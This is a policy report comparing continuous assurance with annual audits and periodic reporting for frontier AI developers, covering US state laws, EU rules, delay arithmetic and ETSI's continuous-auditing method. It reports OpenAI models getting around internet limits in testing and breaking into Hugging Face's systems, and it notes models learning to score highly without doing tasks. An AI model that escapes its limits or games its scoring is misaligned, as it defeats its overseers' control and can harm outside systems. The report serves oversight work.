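# Continuous Assurance and Near-Real-Time Reporting of AI Development Compared with Annual Audits

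## What continuous assurance is and which parts of AI development it would cover

Continuous assurance is a method of checking an organisation while it works. Software collects evidence from the organisation's systems and compares it with preset limits. Within hours or days of the events, independent reviewers turn the results into conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Accountants developed the method for company finances. Researchers now propose it for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because outsiders check those companies mostly at intervals, through yearly audits, quarterly summaries or tests before a release.

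Suppose an auditor certifies in March that the safeguards around a developer's main model work as claimed. Filters block requests for help with weapons, and the company's coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools such as files and the web, needs a person's approval before it changes live software. By June the developer has replaced the model, connected the agent to the company's email and dropped the approval step for most changes. The certificate is valid for another nine months, but while it may have been accurate in March, it no longer describes the system in use.

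Real models change on about this timescale. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how long an audit result stays true. In September 2025, four language models from different companies were given the same startup pitch and asked how much to invest, with the founder's name and university varied between requests. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired two of the models, and the hosting service Together AI had withdrawn a third from the route the study used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. When it was given the same prompts again, its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths as large as the year before.

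On this evidence, one-off audits have some value. Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs, on models from five companies, so the direction of the bias persisted beyond the models in which Facchini first measured it. But its size, the number a regulator would use, did change. Facchini could not establish what had altered GPT-4.1's answers and chose the hypotheses about change only after collecting the data, so the study is better read as a well-documented case than as a test. It also concerns firms that buy access to a model and may never learn that it has changed. Developers know when they change their own models, so they are the natural place to collect evidence continuously.

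### The parts of an audit

Every audit, whether annual or continuous, starts from criteria that describe the condition the audited activity should be in. The criteria can come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy. The auditor then collects evidence of the actual condition, such as test results, access records and interviews with staff. Any gap between the actual condition and the criteria is a finding. In the example above, the criterion might be that no agent changes live software without a person's approval. The evidence would be a record of every change and who approved it, and the finding would be a list of changes that nobody approved. The auditor still has to judge whether forty such cases in a month amount to a broken safeguard or a passing lapse. That judgement is credible only if the auditor is independent, meaning free of interests and pressures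 that would bias it. The auditor then reports the conclusion in writing to people who could not have inspected the evidence themselves.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to the leading AI developers. Their auditors would check a company's practices and its safety and security claims, with deep access to information that the company does not publish. They loosely estimate that the lightest of four levels of audit, which takes from several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the next level up would cost a million dollars or more. The cost largely explains why audits come at intervals. But they warn that a conclusion about an AI system "may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks", which can be less time than the audit took.

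Software can speed up evidence gathering more easily than the other parts of an audit. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) observed that most AI audits were one-off exercises in which people worked through documents by hand. It separates static evidence, such as records of design decisions, from dynamic evidence, which a system produces as it trains or runs. One of its cases was a government agency's program for extracting details from environmental permits. An auditor can learn from a document who built such a program, but needs running records to see how confident the program has been in its answers each month. Software can collect those records automatically, though people still had to decide what to record and what the records meant.

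### Monitoring, auditing and assurance

Accountants automated this kind of checking first. Around 1990 Miklos Vasarhelyi and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built audit software into the company's systems. Their Continuous Process Auditing System read billing data as the company processed it and raised an alarm when a figure fell outside its expected range. The finance magazine CFO reported that AT&T tested the system for four years and never put it into service, but a 1999 paper that Vasarhelyi co-wrote describes it as in use. Opponents inside the company complained that the system was monitoring, not auditing, and Vasarhelyi replied that "Auditing is supervision."

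That 1999 paper, by Alexander Kogan, Ephraim Sudit and Vasarhelyi, set out a programme of research on continuous online auditing. In the same year, the Canadian and American accountants' institutes jointly published a definition of continuous auditing as a method that lets independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events they cover or shortly afterwards. The definition does not specify the technology.

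The complaint at AT&T still applies, because the same software can be used for two different jobs. A billing department that monitors its own figures learns about its mistakes sooner, but this gives nobody else a new reason to trust it. The terms therefore differ in who does the work and who may rely on it.

| Term | Who does the work | Who may rely on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The staff who run the systems, with the company's risk and compliance teams | Managers, who use it to find and fix problems |
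| Continuous auditing | Auditors independent of the staff who run the systems | The board and senior management, and outsiders if the auditor comes from outside |
| Continuous assurance | Auditors who combine their own checks with tests of the company's monitoring | Regulators, customers, insurers and the public |

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for auditors who work inside organisations, publishes the current professional definitions. Its *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (third edition, 2025) defines continuous auditing as ongoing, technology-enabled assessment of risks and controls. A control is any action management takes to keep a risk within limits, such as a filter or an approval step. Auditors now examine larger samples of transactions continuously instead of smaller samples periodically. Continuous monitoring is management's own ongoing review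 of whether its controls work. Assurance comes from combining the auditors' continuous auditing with their tests of management's monitoring.

Two details of the IIA's guidance matter for AI. First, auditors should do more of their own testing where managers monitor less. Where managers monitor thoroughly, auditors can concentrate on whether that monitoring is reliable, for instance by looking at how managers responded to past alarms. If auditors hand their tools over to management, they must take care not to end up owning the monitoring, since they would then be judging their own work. Second, "continuous" testing can be done at intervals, with the frequency depending on the risk and on how fast the process moves. The IIA suggests daily tests for duplicate payments and monthly scans for missing software updates.

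The table differs from the IIA's approach in its intended readers. The IIA writes for internal auditors, who report to the board and senior management, but the people most exposed to a dangerous AI system are outside the company. Researchers disagree about whether internal auditors can serve those people too. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) stress in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an internal audit team reporting to the board can see almost everything and can look more often than most outsiders. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors, on their own, too close to the company to give credible assurance. The two positions are compatible if insiders run the checks continuously and outsiders test the insiders' work. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for running checks of this general kind.

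### The stages of the pipeline

A developer makes and uses a model in a series of overlapping steps called the development pipeline, and usually has several models at different points in it. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit cycle spans about three of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text, code and images and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next piece of the material. A large run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The weights change at every training step, often several times a minute, while the plan for the run (the mix of data and the amount of computing power budgeted) changes far less often. Outsiders can follow this stage by comparing a company's computing power with the uses it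 has declared, a practice known as compute accounting. Brundage and colleagues regard it as a safeguard against undisclosed training runs, but one that is technically hard to do well.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Behaviour can change quickly because engineers add tasks and revise the scoring during the run, and because a model can learn to get high scores without doing the task. Such a habit may develop within days, long before any scheduled formal test.

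Throughout both kinds of training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, every few hours or so, mainly so that they can restart after a hardware fault. Checkpoints also give testers a fixed version of the model to examine. However, a test result is established only for the checkpoint that was tested. If training continues for another month, somebody has to decide whether the result still holds for the finished model.

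Outside evaluators have most often had access at the testing stage. There the developer, sometimes with their help, measures what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. A result can become outdated even if the weights stay fixed, because attackers find new ways around safeguards. Gomez and colleagues judge that this makes assurance about a model's behaviour decay fastest. They also doubt that audits of behaviour are feasible for unreleased models that engineers revise rapidly, which would leave a gap in coverage of the newest models.

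Companies then use many models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. This internal deployment has no natural moment for an inspection. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how engineers may train an internal model further on the company's own code, making it better at navigating the company's systems. They may also give it new tools, or split one assessed model into several variants that then develop separately. If the company treats each change as too small to matter, the changes together never trigger a new review. US rules combine fixed intervals with triggers that companies define themselves, and a quarterly report on a constantly changing system may be only a snapshot. Permissions deserve particular attention at this stage, since an engineer can widen an agent's access in minutes without changing the model.

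After releasing a model, a provider can still change the model itself, the filters around it, the tools attached to it or the terms of access, each on its own timetable. GitHub (2026) announced on 9 June that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, was available in its coding assistant, Copilot, and suspended access on 12 June. Facchini records that when Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July, its weights were unchanged but it had a new safety filter. An audit of the filter from early June would already have been out of date. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and on 8 October began sending requests made under that name to the model's successor. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 7 August 2026 lists two new tiers of access to its security tools for approved defenders, and its release notes for 10 September describe a new service for building agents that connect to a customer's own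 tools.

Some changes after release are never announced. Facchini ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the same task twice within five weeks in September and October 2026. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations of the amount invested. OpenAI's documentation says that infrastructure adjustments, made a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model, but no document shows that one occurred in those weeks. The conditions in which a system is used can also change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points to shifts in the data a system receives, people adapting their behaviour to it, and unplanned uses, and gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users had coaxed it into posting abuse. Tests before release could have covered only some of these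 changes.

Outside the pipeline, the company's board, safety committees and rules about who may approve a release change slowly, and Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about them as the most durable. Access controls and logging fall in between. Brundage and colleagues accordingly keep the yearly or half-yearly audit for governance and safety culture, call for a review whenever a training run, a release or a serious incident occurs, and reserve automated monitoring for what changes fastest, such as settings and the behaviour of released models. On this view, continuous assurance adds little to an annual review of a board's minutes, but a great deal wherever an engineer can change the system at any time.

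The value of continuous assurance to outsiders depends on what its reports contain at each stage, from a training run to an agent working on the company's own code, and on how continuous checks differ in practice from periodic audits and the reports that the law already requires. It also depends on what makes the conclusions reliable, given that the company under examination produces most of the evidence.

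## How often AI developers must report today and how late problems surface

As of December 2026, the largest AI developers must file regular reports every three, six or twelve months, and must report incidents within days or hours of discovering them. No rule requires them to send regulators live data. A problem that a developer overlooks can therefore stay hidden from outsiders for most of a year, and a brief one may never be discovered.

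### The rules in December 2026

Three American states have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 took effect this year, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an outside audit. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

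The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how developers can meet the Act's duties. At federal level in the United States there is only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

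| Rule | What the developer reports | Interval or deadline | Recipient | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | The law names nobody |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Office of Emergency Services |
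| Illinois SB 315 | Audit of compliance | Yearly from 2028; no deadline for the auditor; publication within 30 days of receipt | The public, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Independent auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As in California | State emergency agency | The yearly auditor, for compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency agency and Attorney General; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority | The same two offices |
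| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same office |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has reached, or will reach, the training threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Report on a model's risks and safeguards | By release; then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office | AI Office, with independent evaluators testing many of the models |
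| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | AI Office |
| White House Accord | External audit of safety controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Independent committee of the company's board | External auditor |

California requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The law does not set how often developers must carry out these assessments, so a developer that does none in a quarter has nothing to summarise. Developers may also use another reasonable reporting schedule if they tell the state in writing. Illinois adopted the same wording. Neither state receives the underlying evidence, such as test results or records of what agents did.

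Incident reports are due much sooner. California law gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and a note of whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised summary once a year, starting on 1 January 2027.

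Few events qualify, however. Illinois defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's definition is essentially the same. Three require actual harm: an injury or death after someone gains access to a model's weights, an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind covers near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

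*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the wording above, a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars is reportable only if it also involved deception of that dangerous kind. The state incident rules largely omit events like this, which continuous monitoring would be most useful for catching while they are still small.

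### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that covers its safety framework, published reports and quarterly summaries. The framework is the developer's written procedure for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take nothing away. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

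The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report and does not fix the period the audit must cover. The audit does not have to cover the incident deadlines, which are in a different section, but the auditor does check whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents.

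Lawyers disagree about when some of these duties begin. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a record of the bill's passage, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. The incident section has no separate start date, so on the wording alone, incident reporting begins when the Act takes effect in 2027. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) instead gives 2028 for incident reports as well.

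Another provision of the Act does tie a filing to events. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with its name, addresses, owners and contact people, and renew it each year or as soon as that information materially changes. A developer that moves its headquarters may therefore have to file again before its annual renewal, but the provision requires no filing when a developer gives an agent access to its live software. A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework determines which modifications are substantial.

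New York's law differs from the other two mainly in administration. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that New York, like Illinois, requires large developers to make registration-style disclosures and pay towards the cost of oversight, and that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but both deadlines depend on somebody at the developer recognising the incident.

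### The European duties and the White House Accord

The EU's rules come closest to following a model through its development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the training threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computing power for a large run in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. None of the American rules in the table requires a notice at this stage.

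For a developer that signs the Code, the next document is a model report, which explains the risks the developer assessed, the tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. The developer must update it if it has reason to believe that this justification no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. This material-change trigger covers changes to a model's tools that would be missed under a fixed schedule, but the developer still decides, at least at first, whether a change is big enough to require an update. The most capable models also need an update every six months as a backstop, which a developer can skip if the model has not changed.

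The Code also commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, but it allows exceptions, for example when a developer searches and finds no qualified evaluator. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The categories are broader than the American ones because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if it injures nobody.

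The White House Accord has the nearest dates but the least legal force. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control. Developers monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent board committee oversees all three layers and receives the reports.

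The Accord contained no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. An audit needs criteria, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would apply.

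### What a live feed would require

A live feed would need at least a defined set of measurements, a machine-readable format, a connection to the recipient and someone there with the authority to act on the data. No rule in the table asks for all four, though several ask for some of them. The Accord and the EU Code both expect developers to monitor models in use, but the monitoring data stay inside the company. Illinois requires developers to publish the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about a model. Because these summaries appear at release, software could use them to compare models but not to track a single model from day to day.

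The European Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means to evaluate it. It could repeat such evaluations, but the Act treats each one as a separate exercise. In the terms used for financial audits, these rules require some continuous monitoring and a good deal of periodic reporting, but no continuous assurance.

### How long a fault goes unreported

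Suppose a report covers a period of length T and arrives a time L after the period ends. A fault that begins at time t within the period waits T − t for the period to end, and then L for the report. Its delay is therefore T − t + L. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, T − t averages half of T, and so:

average delay = T/2 + L

If a yearly audit reports three months after the year ends, a fault takes an average of 6 + 3 = 9 months to surface. The delay ranges from three months for a fault that begins on 31 December to fifteen months for one that begins on 1 January. If a quarterly report arrives a month after the quarter ends, the average delay is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 months.

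| Schedule | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit, report after three months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Quarterly check, report after one month | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Weekly check, report after two days | 2 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| Daily check, report after one day | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days |

Three months is a reasonable guess for the lag in Illinois, given how long Brundage and colleagues expect even the lightest audit to take and the 30 days the developer then has to publish. Outsiders would read about the average fault after nine months, and by then the developer will have released two or three newer models at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite.

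For the yearly audit, checking more often helps most, because half the period accounts for six of the nine months of average delay. For the quarterly report, moving to monthly checks with the same one-month lag cuts the average delay only from 2.5 months to 1.5, and two thirds of what remains is lag. After that, a developer or regulator gains more by reviewing results and writing them up faster, since even daily checks leave an average delay of about a month if findings wait a month for approval.

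These averages assume that the check always finds the fault. If each check instead has a probability p of finding it, independently of earlier checks, the fault gets past (1 − p)/p checks on average before one finds it, which adds T × (1 − p)/p to the delay. An audit that finds half of such faults adds another full period, so the yearly average rises from 9 months to 21 and the quarterly average from 2.5 to 5.5. The true delay could be longer, because an auditor who overlooks a fault once may overlook it again for the same reason. Frequent checks therefore make up for some weakness in each check, but only if they don't tend to miss the same faults.

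Deadlines for incident reports limit only the last part of this delay. California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours start when the developer discovers the incident or has grounds to believe one occurred. If a developer discovers a loss of control only at its next quarterly review, the average delay under California's deadline is a month and a half plus the 15 days, or about two months. If a monitor flags the same event within an hour and staff understand it within a day, the report reaches New York within about four days. Both developers have met their deadlines, and the rules don't reward the one with better monitoring, which will have more incidents to report.

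### Faults that end before anyone looks

Other faults end before the auditor arrives. An engineer might remove the approval step for a coding agent for two weeks to finish a project and then restore it, leaving no record. An auditor who inspects the settings once a year will see the fault only if the inspection falls within those two weeks. If a fault lasts D days and inspections are T days apart, the chance of catching it is D/T when D is shorter than T. For the two-week fault, that is 14/365, or about 4%, with yearly inspections, about 15% with quarterly ones, and a little under half with monthly ones. Fortnightly inspections would always catch it.

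A longer inspection does only a little better. Auditors who watch the setting for w days see the fault if any part of it overlaps with their stay, which has a probability of (D + w)/T. A three-week visit each year would catch the two-week fault about one time in ten. All these figures assume that the timing of the fault is unrelated to the timing of the inspection. A developer usually knows when its auditors are coming, so a deliberate lapse is easier to hide than the formula implies.

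An audit that reads records from the whole year is far better at catching such faults. If the company's systems log every change to live software and who approved it, the two weeks without approvals are still visible the following March. The chance of catching the fault then depends on whether a complete log exists and whether the auditor reads the relevant part, rather than on the date of the visit. Financial auditors use the same principle when they examine a year of transactions after the year has ended.

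The rarer the traces are, the more entries the auditor has to read. If a fraction f of the entries shows the fault and the auditor picks n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose the agent works evenly through the year and every change during the two weeks lacked approval. Then f is 14/365, and a sample of 60 entries finds the fault about 90% of the time. If only one change in a hundred during those weeks lacked approval, the same sample finds it about 2% of the time, and the auditor would need nearly 8,000 entries for a 95% chance. Software that reads every entry avoids this sampling problem.

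Reading the logs does not shorten the delay, because an auditor who discovers in March that the approval step was missing the previous June is still nine months late. The audit also depends on the developer having kept the logs. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to what they reasonably need, and requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years and the audit report for longer, but it sets no such period for records of agents at work. An annual auditor may therefore need eleven-month-old logs that the Act did not require the company to keep.

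### The case for yearly duties

A yearly audit costs little relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the lightest kind costs at most about 0.12% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, argued during the Illinois debate that such requirements were modest for the scale of the technology and should be a foundation for accountability, not its limit.

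Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of startups and small AI companies, disputed that the cost was low, calling the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The revenue threshold largely answers this complaint, since a startup without lawyers is unlikely to earn $500 million a year. But the threshold also weakens cost as an argument for yearly audits, because four light audits a year would still cost a developer at the threshold less than 0.5% of its revenue. If anything prevents more frequent checks, it is probably the supply of qualified auditors and the time of the developer's own engineers.

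Clear liability is a stronger argument for yearly reports. A yearly report has a date, a defined scope and the signature of a lead auditor who certifies the results. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court can compare one signed report with the facts. With a stream of automated alerts, it would first have to decide which alerts were company statements and who was responsible for acting on each. That uncertainty might also lead developers to record less.

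Supporters and critics of the bill disagree over whether auditors can make such judgements. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that the bill would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. His reply addresses the supply of auditors but not TechNet's objection about criteria, and the Act refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The objection is even more serious for continuous checks, because a human auditor can decide in context what "substantially complied" means, but software needs a limit set in advance.

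Yearly audits can also be more thorough. The Illinois auditor has to examine whether the company has given senior staff real authority over safety, and to report the reasons for any deviation. This work takes time and requires interviews and documents. A dashboard can show that nobody reviewed forty alerts in October, but an auditor would have to talk to the person responsible to learn that they had asked for more staff and been refused.

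These arguments support keeping a yearly audit. They give no reason to wait a year before checking an agent's permissions.

### An audit with no due date

The Accord has fewer of these advantages than the Illinois audit. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement. According to Business Standard, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company that misses a deadline under the Accord faces only embarrassment, while a developer that ignores the Illinois audit can be fined.

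A company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract, and the agreed dates don't include a deadline for the auditor to finish. L in the formula therefore has no upper limit, and neither does the delay. Illinois doesn't set a deadline for the auditor either, but its duty at least recurs every year.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but comparison with the Illinois Act supports the criticism. That Act has rules on financial interests, fees and competence that the companies could copy into their contracts this month. Desai also points to a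 commercial service that combines an established security audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter, so auditors can already offer testing more often than once a year.

California may go further. In September 2026 it passed laws to certify independent verification organisations and to register AI auditors. The state is to publish criteria for the verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In November a state report went beyond both laws by recommending required baseline standards, wider incident reporting, and independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting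 even stronger* (2026). The state had also asked experts whether large developers should host auditors on site, a form of embedded assessment. Until legislators act on these proposals, SB 53 leaves Californian regulators with quarterly summaries and the incidents that developers themselves discover.

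## How a periodic audit becomes a running check

None of the rules in force explains how a developer could turn a legal duty into a check that software runs every week. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a method for this, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008). It covers every step from the text of a law to a regularly updated verdict on whether an AI system complies with it. European projects such as EU-SEC and MEDINA had already built prototypes of continuous certification for cloud computing services, according to *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026).

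The EU AI Act does not require the method, but ETSI offers it as one way to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. ETSI expects future European standards to require continuous assessment. It designed the method for one AI system at a time, not for a company that trains, tests and uses many models at once.

### Each step beside an ordinary audit

ETSI compares its method with the audit described in ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*. A management system is an organisation's policies and the processes that carry them out. ETSI used the 2018 edition of the guidelines. ISO replaced it in May 2026 but kept the steps in the same order.

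| Step | Ordinary audit | ETSI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors settle the criteria for one audit | The company keeps a standing list, ready before any check begins |
| Planning | Auditors decide what to examine and who will do it | The company turns each requirement into a measurable limit and sets up the software |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents | Software reads logs, data samples and model files |
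| Findings | Auditors judge the evidence against the criteria | Software compares each measurement with its limit |
| Report | One report at the end | A new compliance status after each cycle |
| Follow-up | Auditors verify later that the company fixed the fault | The next cycle measures again |

In the first step, which ETSI calls scoping, the company gathers requirements from laws, standards, industry practice and its own policies. If requirements conflict, laws take precedence over European standards, which take precedence over industry practice and company policy. A source qualifies only if somebody can derive measurements from it and check parts of it continuously.

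The next step replaces audit planning and involves most of the work. For each source, the company names the qualities at stake, such as accuracy or security, and lists the risks to each. It then writes a requirement for each risk and chooses a metric, meaning a quantity with a unit, and a way to measure it. It must also decide how often to check and how long to keep the evidence, and explain why any pass mark suits the system's use. If the measuring tool contains AI, the company must account for the tool's uncertainty. The company records all this in one human-readable file that also configures the software. A company that builds on someone else's model can have its software query the supplier's results, so that the product's status depends partly on the model's.

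People and organisations with an interest in the system review and approve this file before the checks begin, and again only when the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. ETSI therefore separates the rare approval of the method from the continuous review of the results.

Software then collects the evidence. A cycle can start on a schedule, when the company deploys a new model, or after a warning sign such as a security anomaly. Under the 2018 edition of ISO 19011, auditors are generally expected to rely on samples, but software can read every log entry if the company gives it access.

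The comparison with the limits is mechanical. This is where ETSI's method differs most from an ordinary audit, because people decide what counts as a fault when they choose the metric and the limit, before they see any evidence. If the results miss the limit, the company's status must change to partially compliant or non-compliant.

Follow-up is also automatic, which can go wrong. ETSI gives an invented example of a program that forecasts sales for an online shop. Each day, software calculates an index of how far the shop's current data have drifted from the training data. The index reaches 0.27 against a limit of 0.20, the status becomes temporarily non-compliant, and the company has eight days to retrain the program on recent data. But retraining on recent data almost by definition brings the training data closer to current data, so the index would recover even if the forecasts were no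 better, and the next cycle would record the fault as fixed. An auditor following up in person would probably ask whether the forecasts had improved.

### A worked example: personal data in support tickets

The other example concerns privacy. A company called ACME sells an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for staff. The assistant might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs, where they do not belong. ETSI follows this risk through the whole method:

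| Stage | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | Article 15 of the AI Act and Article 25 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Frequency | Every week, and whenever the company deploys a new version |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data |
| Limit | At most 0.5% |
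| Measurement | An AI model that recognises names, plus a search for patterns such as phone numbers |
| Evidence kept for | 180 days |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, so the system passes |

The requirement allows no leaks, but the limit is suspected leaks in 0.5% of entries. A limit of zero is impractical because scanners raise false alarms, so the example's engineers chose this one and documented that a lower rate was an acceptable risk. At a rate of 0.3%, a system that produced 100,000 entries in July would have had 300 with suspected leaks and still passed.

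The figure also depends on the scanner's accuracy. If the scanner finds only half of the real leaks and raises no false alarms, a reported 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit. Switching to a weaker scanner would therefore improve a company's reported result. ETSI tells companies to identify such uncertainty, yet its own example gives no error rate for the scanner. A reader would also need the weekly results, because one week at 1.2% and no leaks for the rest of July would average about 0.3%. After 180 days, on 28 January 2026, the company could delete the evidence, so an auditor who arrived in March might be unable to recalculate the figure.

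Even so, the running check is much better than a small yearly sample at finding this kind of fault. If 0.3% of entries contain personal data, an auditor who reads 60 entries at random has about a one in six chance of seeing any leak, and cannot tell whether the rate is rising. The scanner's weaknesses are a reason to have it tested independently before relying on its figures.

### Self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification

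ETSI allows three ways to turn the software's report into an official verdict, and the software runs the same way in each. In self-assessment, the provider of the system reviews the report and records its own compliance status. In third-party assessment, the provider gives the report and evidence to an independent body, which reaches its own conclusion. The provider can also open a data connection that continuously sends new results to that body's software. In certification, an accredited body audits the report and issues or withdraws a certificate. If that body has continuous access, it can issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which software could renew or revoke as new data arrive.

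Under certification, the provider is liable for delivering the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly. In financial audit terms, self-assessment is continuous monitoring, and the other two paths are closer to continuous auditing.

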